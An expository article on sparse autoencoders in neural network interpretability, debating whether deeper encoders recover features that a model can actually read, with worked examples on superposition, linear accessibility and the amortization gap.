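# Deeper encoders in sparse autoencoders, and whether features must be linearly readable by the model

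## Background: how a sparse autoencoder reads an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rebuild the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language or vision model, from a few learned parts. Researchers hope that each part will match something a person can name, such as text in Korean or a patch of grass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) describes SAEs as the standard tool for this. The encoder computes how much of each part is present, and the decoder adds the parts back together. The usual encoder is one linear map followed by a threshold. SAEs with deeper encoders tend to rebuild the activity more accurately, but researchers disagree about whether the extra parts they find belong to the larger network.

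### Activations, features and directions

A neural network processes its input layer by layer. At each layer, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the input (a word or word fragment in text, a small patch in an image). This vector is called the activation. Interpreting an activation one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails for language models. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

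Directions seem to work better than entries. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a network as representing features, meaning properties of the input, each with its own direction in the space of activations. If the features have weights z₁, z₂, … and directions d₁, d₂, …, the activation is a weighted sum:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

This is called linear representation. Only the step from the feature weights to the activation has to be linear, so the features can be complicated functions of the input.

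Defining a feature is harder. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans understand, and a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but warned against settling on a definition too early. None of the three requires the network under study to use the property.

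An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it helps when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

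The price is interference. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of the activation with dᵢ. For directions of length one, this gives

dᵢ·x = zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ)

The first term is the desired weight. The second is interference, the sum of the other active features' contributions through their overlap with dᵢ. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, distinguishes two errors that interference can cause. It can make an absent feature look present, or it can push the reading of a present feature below a detection threshold.

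A threshold removes some of this error, and occasionally much of it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two on-or-off features are stored in one dimension with opposite signs, so the activation x is z₁ − z₂. The best purely linear reading explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(x) gives the first feature and ReLU(−x) gives the second. Both are right except when the two features are active together, so the share of variance explained approaches 100% as the features become rarer. This works because the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, whereas positive interference is harder to remove.

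### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Nobody knows the directions of a trained network in advance, so an SAE has to learn them along with the weights. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder turns an activation x into a code z:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a matrix with one row for each entry of the code, and b and c are constant vectors (biases). Each entry of the code is a latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

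x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The vectors dᵢ, one per latent and each of length one, form the dictionary. Training adjusts W, the biases and the dictionary together to make the following loss small, on average, over a large collection of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first part penalizes bad reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, pushes most latents to zero, and the number λ sets the relative weight of the two. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

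Other versions change the nonlinearity. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, list the common choices as ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. JumpReLU zeroes every value below a learned threshold, and TopK keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest. All of these encoders apply a single linear map before the nonlinearity.

Each latent has two directions, a row of W for reading and a column of the dictionary for writing, and these can differ. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the example of a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose directions overlap. Reading along the cat direction also picks up some of the happy feature, but reading along a direction at right angles to "happy" recovers the cat feature perfectly. An encoder can therefore cancel interference by reading along directions that differ from the dictionary's,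 but it can't do so completely for every feature once there are more features than dimensions.

### Sparse inference and the amortization gap

Suppose the dictionary is already fixed. One could forget the encoder and ask, for a single activation, which code explains it best. That problem is sparse inference. Writing Q(z; x) for the loss of a code z on an activation x, its solution is

z*(x) = the code z that minimizes Q(z; x) = ‖x − Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

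(Bias terms do not affect the argument.) The usual algorithms for finding a sparse code are iterative. One of them, ISTA, starts from an all-zero code, adjusts it to reduce the reconstruction error, shrinks every entry towards zero, and repeats both steps until the code converges. After the first pass, each adjustment is based on the remaining reconstruction error, so repetition can return a latent to zero if it looked active only because of interference.

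Solving a fresh problem for each of several billion activations is expensive. An SAE pays the cost once, in training, and afterwards produces a code in one pass. Statisticians call this amortization, and its price is the amortization gap. Mencattini and colleagues write it, for an encoder f, as

gap(x) = Q(f(x); x) − min over z of Q(z; x)

The gap is never negative. It is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough to return the best code and training has found parameters that make it do so. The gap is defined for a fixed dictionary, so a small gap is not evidence that the dictionary is good.

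More training cannot always remove the gap for the usual encoder, a linear map followed by a ReLU. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* for N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M and two or more features can be active together. Suppose such an encoder did recover every code exactly, and consider N inputs, each with a different single active feature. On input i, the value of latent i before the ReLU must equal that feature's weight, and the values of all other latents must be zero or negative. Because the map is linear, adding inputs i and j also adds their latent values. Latent i then receives its correct weight plus its value from input j, and the total must still equal the correct weight, so the value from input j must be zero. The same holds for every pair, so the N-by-N table of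 values has non-zero entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives it rank N. But the encoder computed the table linearly from M-dimensional vectors, so its rank can be at most M, which is less than N.

The theorem requires exact weights on every allowed combination of features. An encoder that doesn't meet this requirement may still do well on most inputs, as O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge when they compare the theorem with earlier, more favourable results on typical data.

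### Represented linearly, or readable linearly?

Elhage and colleagues listed "linearly accessible" features among the benefits of linear representation. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the activation and then applies a nonlinearity, so if a feature has a direction, the neuron can select it in a single step. Garg and colleagues point out that this argument treats two claims as one.

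In a linear representation, the activation x is a weighted sum of fixed feature directions. Feature i is linearly accessible, to within an error ε, if there is one fixed vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·x differs from the feature's weight zᵢ by less than ε on every input under consideration. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that researchers routinely overlook the difference between linear representation and linear accessibility. Without superposition, the directions are linearly independent, so a linear readout can always recover the weights exactly. With superposition, features can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible, and how often this happens in networks of realistic size depends on how many features are active together.

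### Four features in three dimensions

A small example shows the difference. It has activations with three coordinates, and four features. The first three features point along the coordinate axes, e₁ = (1, 0, 0), e₂ = (0, 1, 0) and e₃ = (0, 0, 1). The fourth points along the diagonal, d₄ = (1, 1, 1)/√3 ≈ (0.577, 0.577, 0.577). All weights are zero or positive, and at most two features are active at once.

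d₄ overlaps each axis by 0.577, which is large. Elhage and colleagues score a feature's interference by summing the squared projections of all other features onto its direction. They note that at a score of 1 or more, some group of other features can activate that direction as strongly as the feature itself does. Feature four scores exactly 1. The table gives the dot product of each feature's direction with four possible activations. The last column gives a nonlinear reading, √3 times the smallest coordinate.

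| Activation | along e₁ | along e₂ | along e₃ | along d₄ | √3·min(x₁, x₂, x₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.577 | 0 |
| d₄ | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 1 | 1 |
| e₁ + e₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.155 | 0 |
| e₁ + d₄ | 1.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 1.577 | 1 |

In the third row, feature four is absent from e₁ + e₂, yet its reading is 1.155. This is higher than the reading of either feature that is present, and higher than the reading of 1 that feature four gets when it is alone. A threshold high enough to remove this false positive would therefore also prevent feature four from being detected when it is the only feature present.

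An encoder that used these dot products as its code would have a large amortization gap on e₁ + e₂. Its code (1, 1, 0, 1.155) reconstructs the activation as (1.667, 1.667, 0.667), with a squared error of 1.33 and a penalty of 3.155λ. The correct code (1, 1, 0, 0) has no error and a penalty of 2λ, so the gap is at least 1.33 + 1.155λ.

Better reading directions would help pick out the first three features. For example, if every weight is 0 or 1, a unit that fires when x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ is positive will fire exactly when feature one is present. The next question is whether any unit can do the same for feature four.

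It could not. Let the unit have weights w = (w₁, w₂, w₃) and bias b, and let it fire when w·x + b is above zero. We want it to fire on d₄ alone and to stay silent on the zero activation and on each pair of the e's. Silence on zero requires b ≤ 0. Silence on the pairs requires

w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0,  w₁ + w₃ + b ≤ 0,  w₂ + w₃ + b ≤ 0

Adding the three conditions gives 2(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) + 3b ≤ 0, so the sum of the weights is at most −1.5b. On d₄ the unit's input is that sum divided by √3, plus b, and this is at most

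−1.5b/√3 + b = (1 − 0.866)b = 0.134b

Since b is zero or negative, so is 0.134b. The unit stays silent on d₄, whatever its weights.

The point d₄ is an average of the four activations on which the unit has to be silent, with a share of 0.289 for each pair and 0.134 for zero. A single unit divides space with a flat boundary, so if all four points lie on the silent side, every average of them does too, including d₄. The same fact limits how well a linear map can estimate the feature's weight. Suppose the weights range from 0 to 1 and the estimate is always within ε of the true weight. The estimate is at most ε on zero and on the pairs, so it is also at most ε on d₄, where it must be at least 1 − ε. Therefore ε is at least 0.5, which is no better than the worst-case error from estimating 0.5 for every activation.

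The proof covers ReLU and JumpReLU latents, whose cutoffs are fixed. TopK needs separate treatment because the cutoff for one latent depends on the values of the others. If weights are exactly 0 or 1, a TopK encoder with k = 2 can find the right active set on every allowed input. It uses the rule above for the first three latents, computes 0.4(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) for the fourth, and discards any value that isn't positive. No TopK encoder with k = 2 can do this if weights can be as large as √3. On the input √3e₁, if the fourth latent were positive, either it or another latent that should be inactive would be in the top two. Its value must therefore be at or below zero there, and likewise on √3e₂ and √3e₃. Since d₄ is the average of those three inputs and the encoder is affine before TopK, the fourth latent's value is also at or below zero on d₄, where it should be active.

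None of this means that the information is missing. Coordinate i of the activation is zᵢ + z₄/√3. If feature four is absent, at most two of the others are active, so at least one coordinate is zero and the smallest coordinate is zero. If feature four is present, at most one other feature accompanies it, and the two undisturbed coordinates both equal z₄/√3. Either way

z₄ = √3·min(x₁, x₂, x₃)

with no error at all. Subtracting the smallest coordinate from x₁, x₂ and x₃ then gives the other three weights.

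A ReLU network with two hidden layers and five hidden units computes this, using the identity min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q). The first layer computes ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₃) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Since no coordinate is negative, ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals min(x₁, x₂), which we call m. The second layer computes ReLU(m) and ReLU(m − x₃), and the output is z₄ = √3 (ReLU(m) − ReLU(m − x₃)).

The recovery requires that at most two features be active and that no weight be negative. If three features could be active at once, e₁ + e₂ + e₃ would be the same activation as √3d₄, and no encoder of any depth could tell them apart. If weights could be negative, even two active features would be ambiguous, since e₁ + e₂ equals √3d₄ − e₃. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite the classical condition for signed codes with k active features, which is that no set of 2k or fewer directions is linearly dependent. Here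 k is 2, and any four vectors in three dimensions are dependent, so the condition fails.

The example generalizes beyond three dimensions. Garg and colleagues show that for on-or-off features in general, adding a bias and an increasing activation function to a linear reader does not substantially reduce the number of dimensions it needs.

Suppose a trained network had these activations. Feature four has its own direction, and the activation determines its weight exactly. No single threshold neuron in the next layer could respond to it reliably, but two more layers could compute it, and most networks have enough layers to do so. An SAE with a one-step ReLU encoder would have no reliable latent for feature four, but a small multilayer encoder could give it a perfect one. The dispute is over whether that latent would represent a feature of the model or a quantity that the encoder computed from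 the model's activations.

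## The case for a weak encoder: a feature must be within the model's reach

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues gave a reason to distrust a latent like the one for feature four. Before settling on the SAE, they tried several classic dictionary learning methods, which find the directions and the sparse codes by repeated optimization. They dropped these partly because an SAE scales more easily to billions of activations. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself cannot access. They described the SAE as a weak algorithm and considered this an advantage.

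They supported the worry with two comparisons. Compressed sensing, the recovery of a sparse vector from a small number of linear measurements, is NP-hard in its exact form, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. A neural network certainly isn't solving it exactly on each input. An SAE, by contrast, has much the same architecture as the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers inside a language model, which apply a linear map, a simple nonlinearity and another linear map. So it should be about as good as those layers at reading features out of superposition.

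### What an unrestricted reader could find

A network computes its layer-20 activations from its layer-1 activations, so anything you can work out from layer 20 you could also work out from layer 1, given enough computation. Hoagy Cunningham, who worked on one of the first papers to apply SAEs to language models, developed this point in a January 2024 forum post, *Some additional SAE thoughts*. The amount of information can't increase from one layer to the next, but the layers make particular properties readable by a linear map.

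Only nonlinear steps can make a property linearly readable when it wasn't before. Suppose a linear map M turns the activation x into Mx, and a vector v reads some property from Mx. Since v·(Mx) = (Mᵀv)·x, the vector Mᵀv could already read the same property from x.

Cunningham takes an example from Gurnee and Tegmark, who fitted linear maps to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Llama language models. The predictions improved fairly smoothly with depth, especially in the early layers. But a place name determines the coordinates, so the information is present once the model has taken in the name. A separate network with enough capacity could memorize the coordinates of every place and predict latitude from layer 1, before the model had done any work to compute it. That network could also predict whether the name has an odd number of letters, which the model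 may never compute. (Researchers who fit probes to activations have the same problem when a probe learns the task itself.) So if there is no limit on the network used to read the activations, recovering a property from layer 1 tells us very little about that layer.

However, an SAE with an MLP encoder is still limited in what it can extract. Its input is usually the activation at one position, so it cannot combine information from different words unless the model's attention layers have already brought that information together. If its decoder is linear, each latent must also improve the reconstruction by adding a fixed direction to it.

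A linear decoder limits which computed properties are useful as latents. Suppose two on-or-off features, A and B, have perpendicular unit directions d_A and d_B. An MLP encoder can easily compute the property "exactly one of A and B is present", but the activation is d_A in one case and d_B in the other, and a single latent has only one decoder direction for both. The best single reconstruction is the midpoint of d_A and d_B, which leaves a squared error of 0.5 in each case, while separate latents for A and B leave none. Training therefore doesn't favor the computed property if it can use A and B. A deep SAE, which also has hidden layers in its decoder, lacks this protection, so the layer-20 worry applies more strongly to it.

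### The argument in steps

Bricken and colleagues raised their concern in a few sentences and did not set the reasoning out formally. One reconstruction is:

1. A feature of the model must be something that the model can read from its activations.
2. Each layer reads by applying a linear map and a simple nonlinearity, so the model can read only what one such step can extract.
3. A single-layer encoder is also one such step, so it recovers roughly what the model can read.
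4. A stronger method can recover quantities that one such step cannot extract.
5. The SAE's training loss does not separate those quantities from the ones that the model can read.

A single-layer encoder is therefore the safer choice. Stronger methods can recover more, as feature four shows. The claim about the loss is also correct, since the loss depends only on the activations and not on what the model does with them. The requirement that the model be able to read its features is a proposed definition, and one can reject it, but it is reasonable to want this from a description of a model.

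The weakest step is the inference from what one layer can read to what the whole model can read. It usually rests on Elhage and colleagues' argument that a neuron in the next layer can select any feature that has a direction, but that argument fails for features like feature four. Elhage and colleagues also concede that several layers together can store and retrieve information nonlinearly, though they doubt that networks do this much.

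Their doubt rests on how many neurons nonlinear compression would need. They consider a scheme that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one by rounding the first to one of Z levels and storing the second in the gaps between levels. A ReLU network can approximate this, but they estimate that it needs 12 neurons per level. By their estimate, the scheme begins to beat linear compression at about 36 neurons in total. They also expect gradient descent to have trouble learning it, and point out that the network would have to unpack the numbers before doing much with them. They present the comparison with large models as intuition.

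Feature four is different because it has a direction, and only the reading is nonlinear. The point about limited resources still partly applies, though. The circuit that reads feature four uses five hidden units in two layers for that one feature, and a model with many more features than neurons would not have enough neurons to do this for most of them. This seems a better defence of the weak encoder than the claim that the model cannot do deeper reading at all.

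Cunningham also argues that training should favour activations that are easy to read with the tools the network has, which are largely linear maps. The network has to use its own activations, and if two very different sets of features gave the same activation, the network would have difficulty distinguishing them. A photograph isn't shaped by training in this way, so a viewer may need careful detective work to decide which of two scenes produced it. On this account, a linear encoder is a good prior (a built-in assumption) about where features are likely to be, but not necessarily a strict limit.

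It is unclear how far training goes in this direction. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, training leaves some interference because this lets the network store more features. Cunningham also grants that a single-layer encoder has trouble estimating the sizes of features whose directions overlap, and would like an encoder that fixes this while keeping the linear prior.

If the network does tolerate interference, there is another argument for the weak encoder. In the three-dimensional example, a neuron that reads along d₄ receives 1.155 from the activation e₁ + e₂, so it may fire even though feature four is absent. A perfect encoder correctly outputs zero for feature four, but this hides the model's mistake. An encoder that makes the same mistake might be more useful for predicting what the model will do next. A single-layer encoder can make this kind of mistake, but its mistakes may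 not match the model's, because training fits its weights to reconstruction and doesn't use the weights of the next layer.

### One layer and many

Suppose the activations with feature four occur at layer 10 of a 20-layer network. Two more layers could compute the feature's weight, and the network has ten left. If the same activations occur just before the output, no layers are left to do this. Whether a feature is within the model's reach therefore depends on the layer, and the resemblance between an SAE and an MLP layer justifies a one-step encoder only where the model has a single step left to read the feature. Whether transformers, the networks behind current language models, do read features over several layers is an empirical question.

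Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on the outputs of the MLP neurons in a single-layer transformer, where no later neurons take these activations as input. The activations pass only through a linear map, a rescaling step and another linear map to the logits, the scores for each possible next token. The worry about strong methods was therefore most reasonable for the model they studied, although on a strict reading even the ReLU in their own encoder goes beyond what the rest of that model can do. They noted that the nearly linear path to the output made linear features more likely in this model, so the results might carry over less well to models with more layers.

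O'Neill and colleagues respond directly to the objection. They call the restriction to single-layer encoders "overly restrictive", because a transformer's representations come out of many rounds of attention and MLP computation. But the objection concerns the computation that follows the activation, not the computation that produced it. A network can take nine layers to work out that a text is sarcastic and then write the result along one direction, where the next layer reads it in a single step.

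Counting that computation still favours O'Neill and colleagues. They trained an MLP encoder with one hidden layer on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. Their encoder has two nonlinear steps, and the model's remaining layers can perform at least as many. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an encoder that repeats a linear map and a sparsifying step five times, with similar results for three to ten repetitions. Five steps are well within what a model with dozens of layers can still perform at its midpoint, but more than it can perform near its end.

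An encoder's power depends on its width as well as its depth, and a standard SAE is already much wider than the layer it resembles. The largest SAE of Bricken and colleagues had 256 times as many latents as the MLP layer it was trained on had neurons. The model might be able to read any one of those latents in a single step, but it couldn't read all of them in one layer of its own size. If an encoder should be limited to what the model can do with its own resources, a wide single-layer encoder is open to the same objection as a deep one.

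The comparison with NP-hard problems is of limited help because NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all dictionaries and activations, and many particular cases are easy. O'Neill and colleagues cite the standard result that if K of N features are active in an M-dimensional space, and every small group of directions is close to perpendicular, recovery is possible with high probability once M exceeds a constant times K log(N/K). Their dictionary for GPT-2 Small had 16,896 latents in 768 dimensions, and their standard SAE used about 36 latents per activation. With natural logarithms, K log(N/K) is then about 220, so M is large enough if the constant is below about 3.5.

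This calculation assumes that the SAE's own sparsity is accurate. Real dictionaries may also break the condition on directions, since Bricken and colleagues found that related features tend to cluster together. Sparse inference could be hard inside such a cluster. But the classic methods that worried them do not solve the NP-hard problem, since, as they say, those methods solve a relaxed version or search greedily. An MLP encoder, like the model, does a fixed amount of arithmetic per activation. It may still recover something that the model cannot read, but NP-hardness is no reason to think so.

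Cunningham also reports a more direct test by Aidan Ewart, another early SAE researcher. Ewart tried a multilayer encoder, found it difficult to match the standard encoder's performance, and got latents that seemed less interpretable. Cunningham thinks the deeper encoder had lost the helpful linear prior. The trouble with performance suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the training probably went wrong. A deeper encoder with a wide enough hidden layer should do at least as well as a shallow one on the training objective, because it can pass the activation through unchanged, using x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and then imitate the shallow encoder. The report is informal and gives no numbers, and O'Neill and colleagues later got better results with their MLP encoder.

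Cunningham's own experiments raise a different problem for one-step reading. A model might build a feature gradually, so that the ingredients are present at layer 10 but the finished feature is ready only at layer 20. Cunningham trained a small stack of MLP layers to map pairs of symbols to outputs, then measured how close the network was to the right answer after each layer. The error fell steadily from layer to layer, even for individual pairs, and the network got most pairs right only near the end. Cunningham takes this as inconclusive evidence that real models refine many features layer by layer, perhaps without any natural representation in between.

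A strong encoder at layer 10 might extract a finished feature that the model itself won't have until layer 20, which is what advocates of weak encoders worry about. But if the model does take ten layers to extract the feature, then a one-step encoder is a poor guide to what the model can get out of its layer-10 activations.

### What a single-layer encoder lets through

Using a weak encoder is not enough to exclude quantities that the model never uses. Take A and B again, and suppose that they are sometimes present together. With one latent for each, the activation d_A + d_B incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A third latent, pointing midway between the two, can reconstruct the same activation alone with a weight of √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors a latent for "A and B", even if the model never combines them. A single-layer encoder can compute this latent.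 If a and b are the readings along the two directions, the combined latent is ReLU(√2(a + b − 1)), and the other two become ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a).

Bricken and colleagues' SAEs found hundreds of latents for the word "the" in particular contexts, such as physics texts. They had expected one latent for the word and another for the subject. They thought the sparsity penalty might have produced these combinations, but that the model probably also represents some of them, because a combined feature allows more precise predictions of the noun that follows. The encoder's simplicity was not enough to establish whether the model does represent them.

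They acknowledged that an SAE's latents could in theory reflect the training data alone, so as another safeguard they checked the latents' effects on the model's output. For a latent that responds to Arabic script, they subtracted its contribution from the activation and ran the rest of the model, which then predicted Arabic characters less well.

This check applies to a latent from any encoder, as long as the decoder is linear, and it is better evidence of a connection to the model than the encoder's shape. But it does not establish that the model reads the latent. For example, removing feature four from an activation lowers all three coordinates, so a neuron that reads only the first coordinate will respond, even though its output cannot distinguish feature four from feature one.

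### Tracing a latent to the weights

There is also a practical case for the single-layer encoder, and it does not depend on how the model reads. Researchers often want to know which earlier parts of the model switch a latent on. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. If r₀ is the initial vector for a token and r₁, r₂, … are the outputs that earlier layers have added, a single-layer encoder computes latent i from

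wᵢ·x = wᵢ·r₀ + wᵢ·r₁ + wᵢ·r₂ + …

where wᵢ is the latent's row of the encoder matrix. Up to the constant terms and the final threshold, each earlier layer makes a separate contribution that one can simply read off. If another SAE has split one of those outputs into latents with directions d′ⱼ, the direct connection from latent j to latent i has strength wᵢ·d′ⱼ. This is a single number that depends only on the weights and is the same for every input.

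If the encoder has a hidden layer, the effect of one contribution on a latent depends on which hidden units are on, and so on all the other contributions. For example, feature four's latent is √3 times the smallest coordinate. Adding 0.1 to the first coordinate raises the latent by about 0.17 if the activation is e₂ + e₃, but does nothing if it is e₁ + e₂. One can still compute the effect for a given input, but there is no fixed connection strength to put in a circuit diagram.

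An MLP encoder makes it harder to trace what activates a latent, but if the decoder stays linear, the latent's effect on the output is no harder to estimate. Bricken and colleagues estimated this effect by multiplying the latent's dictionary direction through the model's remaining weights, with an approximation for the rescaling step. That calculation does not involve the encoder, so it works equally well for a latent from an MLP encoder. It no longer applies directly to a deep SAE, because the decoder is nonlinear too. With one hidden layer on each side of the sparse code, a deep SAE has three nonlinearities to trace through, while a standard SAE has one.

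Even with a standard SAE, tracing through the weights is exact only along direct paths. If a path runs through one of the model's MLP layers, its strength varies with the input, whichever encoder is used. The extra layers in a deeper encoder make tracing harder, which matters most in work on circuits, where the aim is to find the connections between latents. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know when a latent is active, or to steer the model by adding the latent's direction.

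## The case for a stronger encoder: find the code that best explains the activation

Someone who wants to know which features an activation contains, and doesn't need to trace them through the weights, has little reason to prefer a weak encoder. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, it contains those directions whether or not anything reads them. The activation e₁ + e₂ from the three-dimensional example contains features one and two. If an encoder also gives feature four a value of 1.155, that is a measurement error, and the way to fix it is to use a stronger encoder.

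Papers by O'Neill and colleagues and by Barin-Pacela and colleagues both argue along these lines. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full argument. It starts from results in representation learning which imply that a trained classifier linearly represents the variables behind its data. Compressed sensing then gives conditions for recovering those variables from fewer dimensions when few are active at once. Nobody knows the true variables of a real network, so researchers have to check the recovered ones with interpretability scores.

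The linearity result makes the strong assumptions that the hidden variables determine the data through an invertible process, that training reaches the global optimum, and that every variable matters for the task. The last assumption alone would settle much of the dispute, since a network could hardly do well while ignoring a variable that the task depends on. It is much less clear that language models satisfy this assumption.

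Klindt and colleagues also offer some direct evidence from a vision transformer, where adding the activations for an image of an elephant and an image of a pink ball gives roughly the activation for an image of both. Across ten such examples, the match was clearly better than a baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), while adding the raw pixels showed no such effect (p ≈ 0.88). This supports additivity for pairs of large objects, which is a much simpler case than tens of thousands of fine-grained features.

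Barin-Pacela and colleagues add an argument against learned encoders in general. If feature A always occurred with feature B in the training data, an encoder can learn to treat evidence for B as evidence for A, and will then fail when A occurs with C. Sparse inference avoids this because it uses only the activation and the dictionary. An MLP encoder also learns from examples, so extra depth does not remove the problem. Taken strictly, the case for finding the best code implies solving the sparse inference problem separately for each activation, which an MLP encoder only approximates, using less compute.

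### When there is one correct code

The view needs the activation to determine the code, and this depends on the dictionary. Write D for the matrix whose columns are the dictionary directions, so that Dz is the weighted sum for a code z. Suppose that at most k latents are active at once. A standard sufficient condition is the restricted isometry property, which requires some δ below 1 such that

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

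for every v with at most 2k non-zero entries. In words, D roughly preserves the length of sparse vectors. If two codes z and z′ gave the same activation, D(z − z′) would be zero. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, so the left-hand inequality forces z = z′.

The condition also applies when reconstruction is imperfect. If both codes reconstruct the activation to within a distance η, then D(z − z′) has length at most 2η, and the codes differ by at most 2η/√(1 − δ). A code that reconstructs well must therefore be close to the right one when δ is small, but very different codes can reconstruct equally well when δ is near 1.

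The bad case arises, for example, when a dictionary contains two perpendicular unit directions d₁ and d₂ as well as u = (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and v = (d₁ − d₂)/√2. The activation 2d₁ + d₂ can then also be written as 2.12u + 0.71v. Both codes have two active latents and no error. An L1 penalty is lower for the second, whose weights add up to 2.83 instead of 3, but that isn't evidence about how the network built the activation, and a stronger encoder can't determine this either.

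*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that, for some dictionaries, any sparse, continuous encoder can be replaced by another encoder that has the same reconstruction error but activates different latents on some inputs. The forum post *Standard SAEs might be incoherent* gives an example of this ambiguity from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. It is therefore safe to speak of "the true code" only when the dictionary satisfies something like the restricted isometry property, at least for the combinations of latents that actually occur. Real dictionaries contain clusters of similar directions, which makes this condition doubtful for some latents.

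One version of this view does not assume that a true code exists. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) treats an SAE as a scheme for communicating activations. The sender transmits the decoder once and then a code for each activation, and the receiver uses them to rebuild the activations. The paper notes that with enough data, the codes make up almost all of the message's length. A good explanation on this account is a short message that reproduces the activations accurately, and the encoder can be however complex because it is not part of the message.

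This is a good argument for a free encoder if the aim is to describe activations, but a weaker one if the aim is to describe the network's mechanisms, because the description length doesn't depend on what the network reads. *Interpretability as Compression* does not guarantee that an SAE's features are the true generating factors of the system.

### What the theorem establishes

O'Neill and colleagues prove that a single-layer encoder must have an amortization gap under certain assumptions. They assume that any K of a code's N entries can be active together, with any values, where K is at least 2. They also assume that a linear map with the restricted isometry property takes these codes to M dimensions, where K log(N/K) ≤ M < N. The gap then follows from rank, because the encoder's values before the nonlinearity span at most M dimensions.

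The restricted isometry property makes the problem solvable (up to the signs of the weights), so the failure is due to the encoder, not to missing information. The rank argument itself does not use this property. The result applies only to a single pass. An encoder with several layers, or one that refines its code repeatedly, is not subject to the rank limit, but training is not guaranteed to find a good one.

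Because a single wrong code is enough for the proof, the theorem leaves the size of the gap open. Measurements on real models point in different directions:

- *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained encoders with an iterative method, orthogonal matching pursuit, on the same frozen dictionaries. The measure is the share of the language model's performance that survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation. With only seven non-zero numbers in each dictionary direction, the iterative method raised this share by 0.073 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 for Llama-3.2-1B. These were unusually compressed dictionaries, and the gap was largest where the compression was most severe.
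- A research summary from IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes an attempt to reduce the "nonlinear" part of SAE error, which may persist however many latents one adds. Optimizing the codes for each activation reduced it only slightly.

A small average gap could still matter for particular latents. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* argues that using one shared encoder conflicts with finding the best code for each input, and connects this conflict to familiar defects such as latents that never fire or fire too often.

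The theorem also doesn't show what the model uses, because it covers only a set of codes, a linear map and an encoder, not the model's later layers. It can show that a single-layer encoder misses something in the activation, but a defender of weak encoders can accept this and reply that the later layers miss it too.

### Tests with known answers

O'Neill and colleagues estimated the gap on synthetic data, where they knew the right codes. Most of their tests used N = 16 features in M = 8 dimensions, with K = 3 active at a time. They scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average absolute correlation between each true feature's values and those of the learned latent paired with it. A perfect score is 1. The same procedure can compare true and learned dictionary directions.

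They ran three versions of the task. In the first, which is the easiest to interpret, they trained the encoders directly on the true codes, which removes the dictionary from the problem. In the second, they fixed the true dictionary and trained only the encoder. In the third, each method had to learn both, as a real SAE does. Where possible, they also ran iterative sparse inference, which started from the SAE's codes in the second version and learned its own dictionary in the third.

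| Known in advance | Code MCC of the MLP encoder, relative to the single-layer encoder | Code MCC of iterative inference, relative to the single-layer encoder |
|---|---|---|
| True codes | about 0.1 higher | not applicable |
| True dictionary | nearly 10% higher | higher still |
| Neither | slightly higher | more than 10% higher |

The top row is the clearest evidence that depth helps an encoder. Wider hidden layers did better, and the advantage grew slightly in a larger test with N = 1,000, M = 200 and K = 20. But in the small test the MLP reached an MCC of only about 0.6, rising to about 0.8 when some features were much more common than others.

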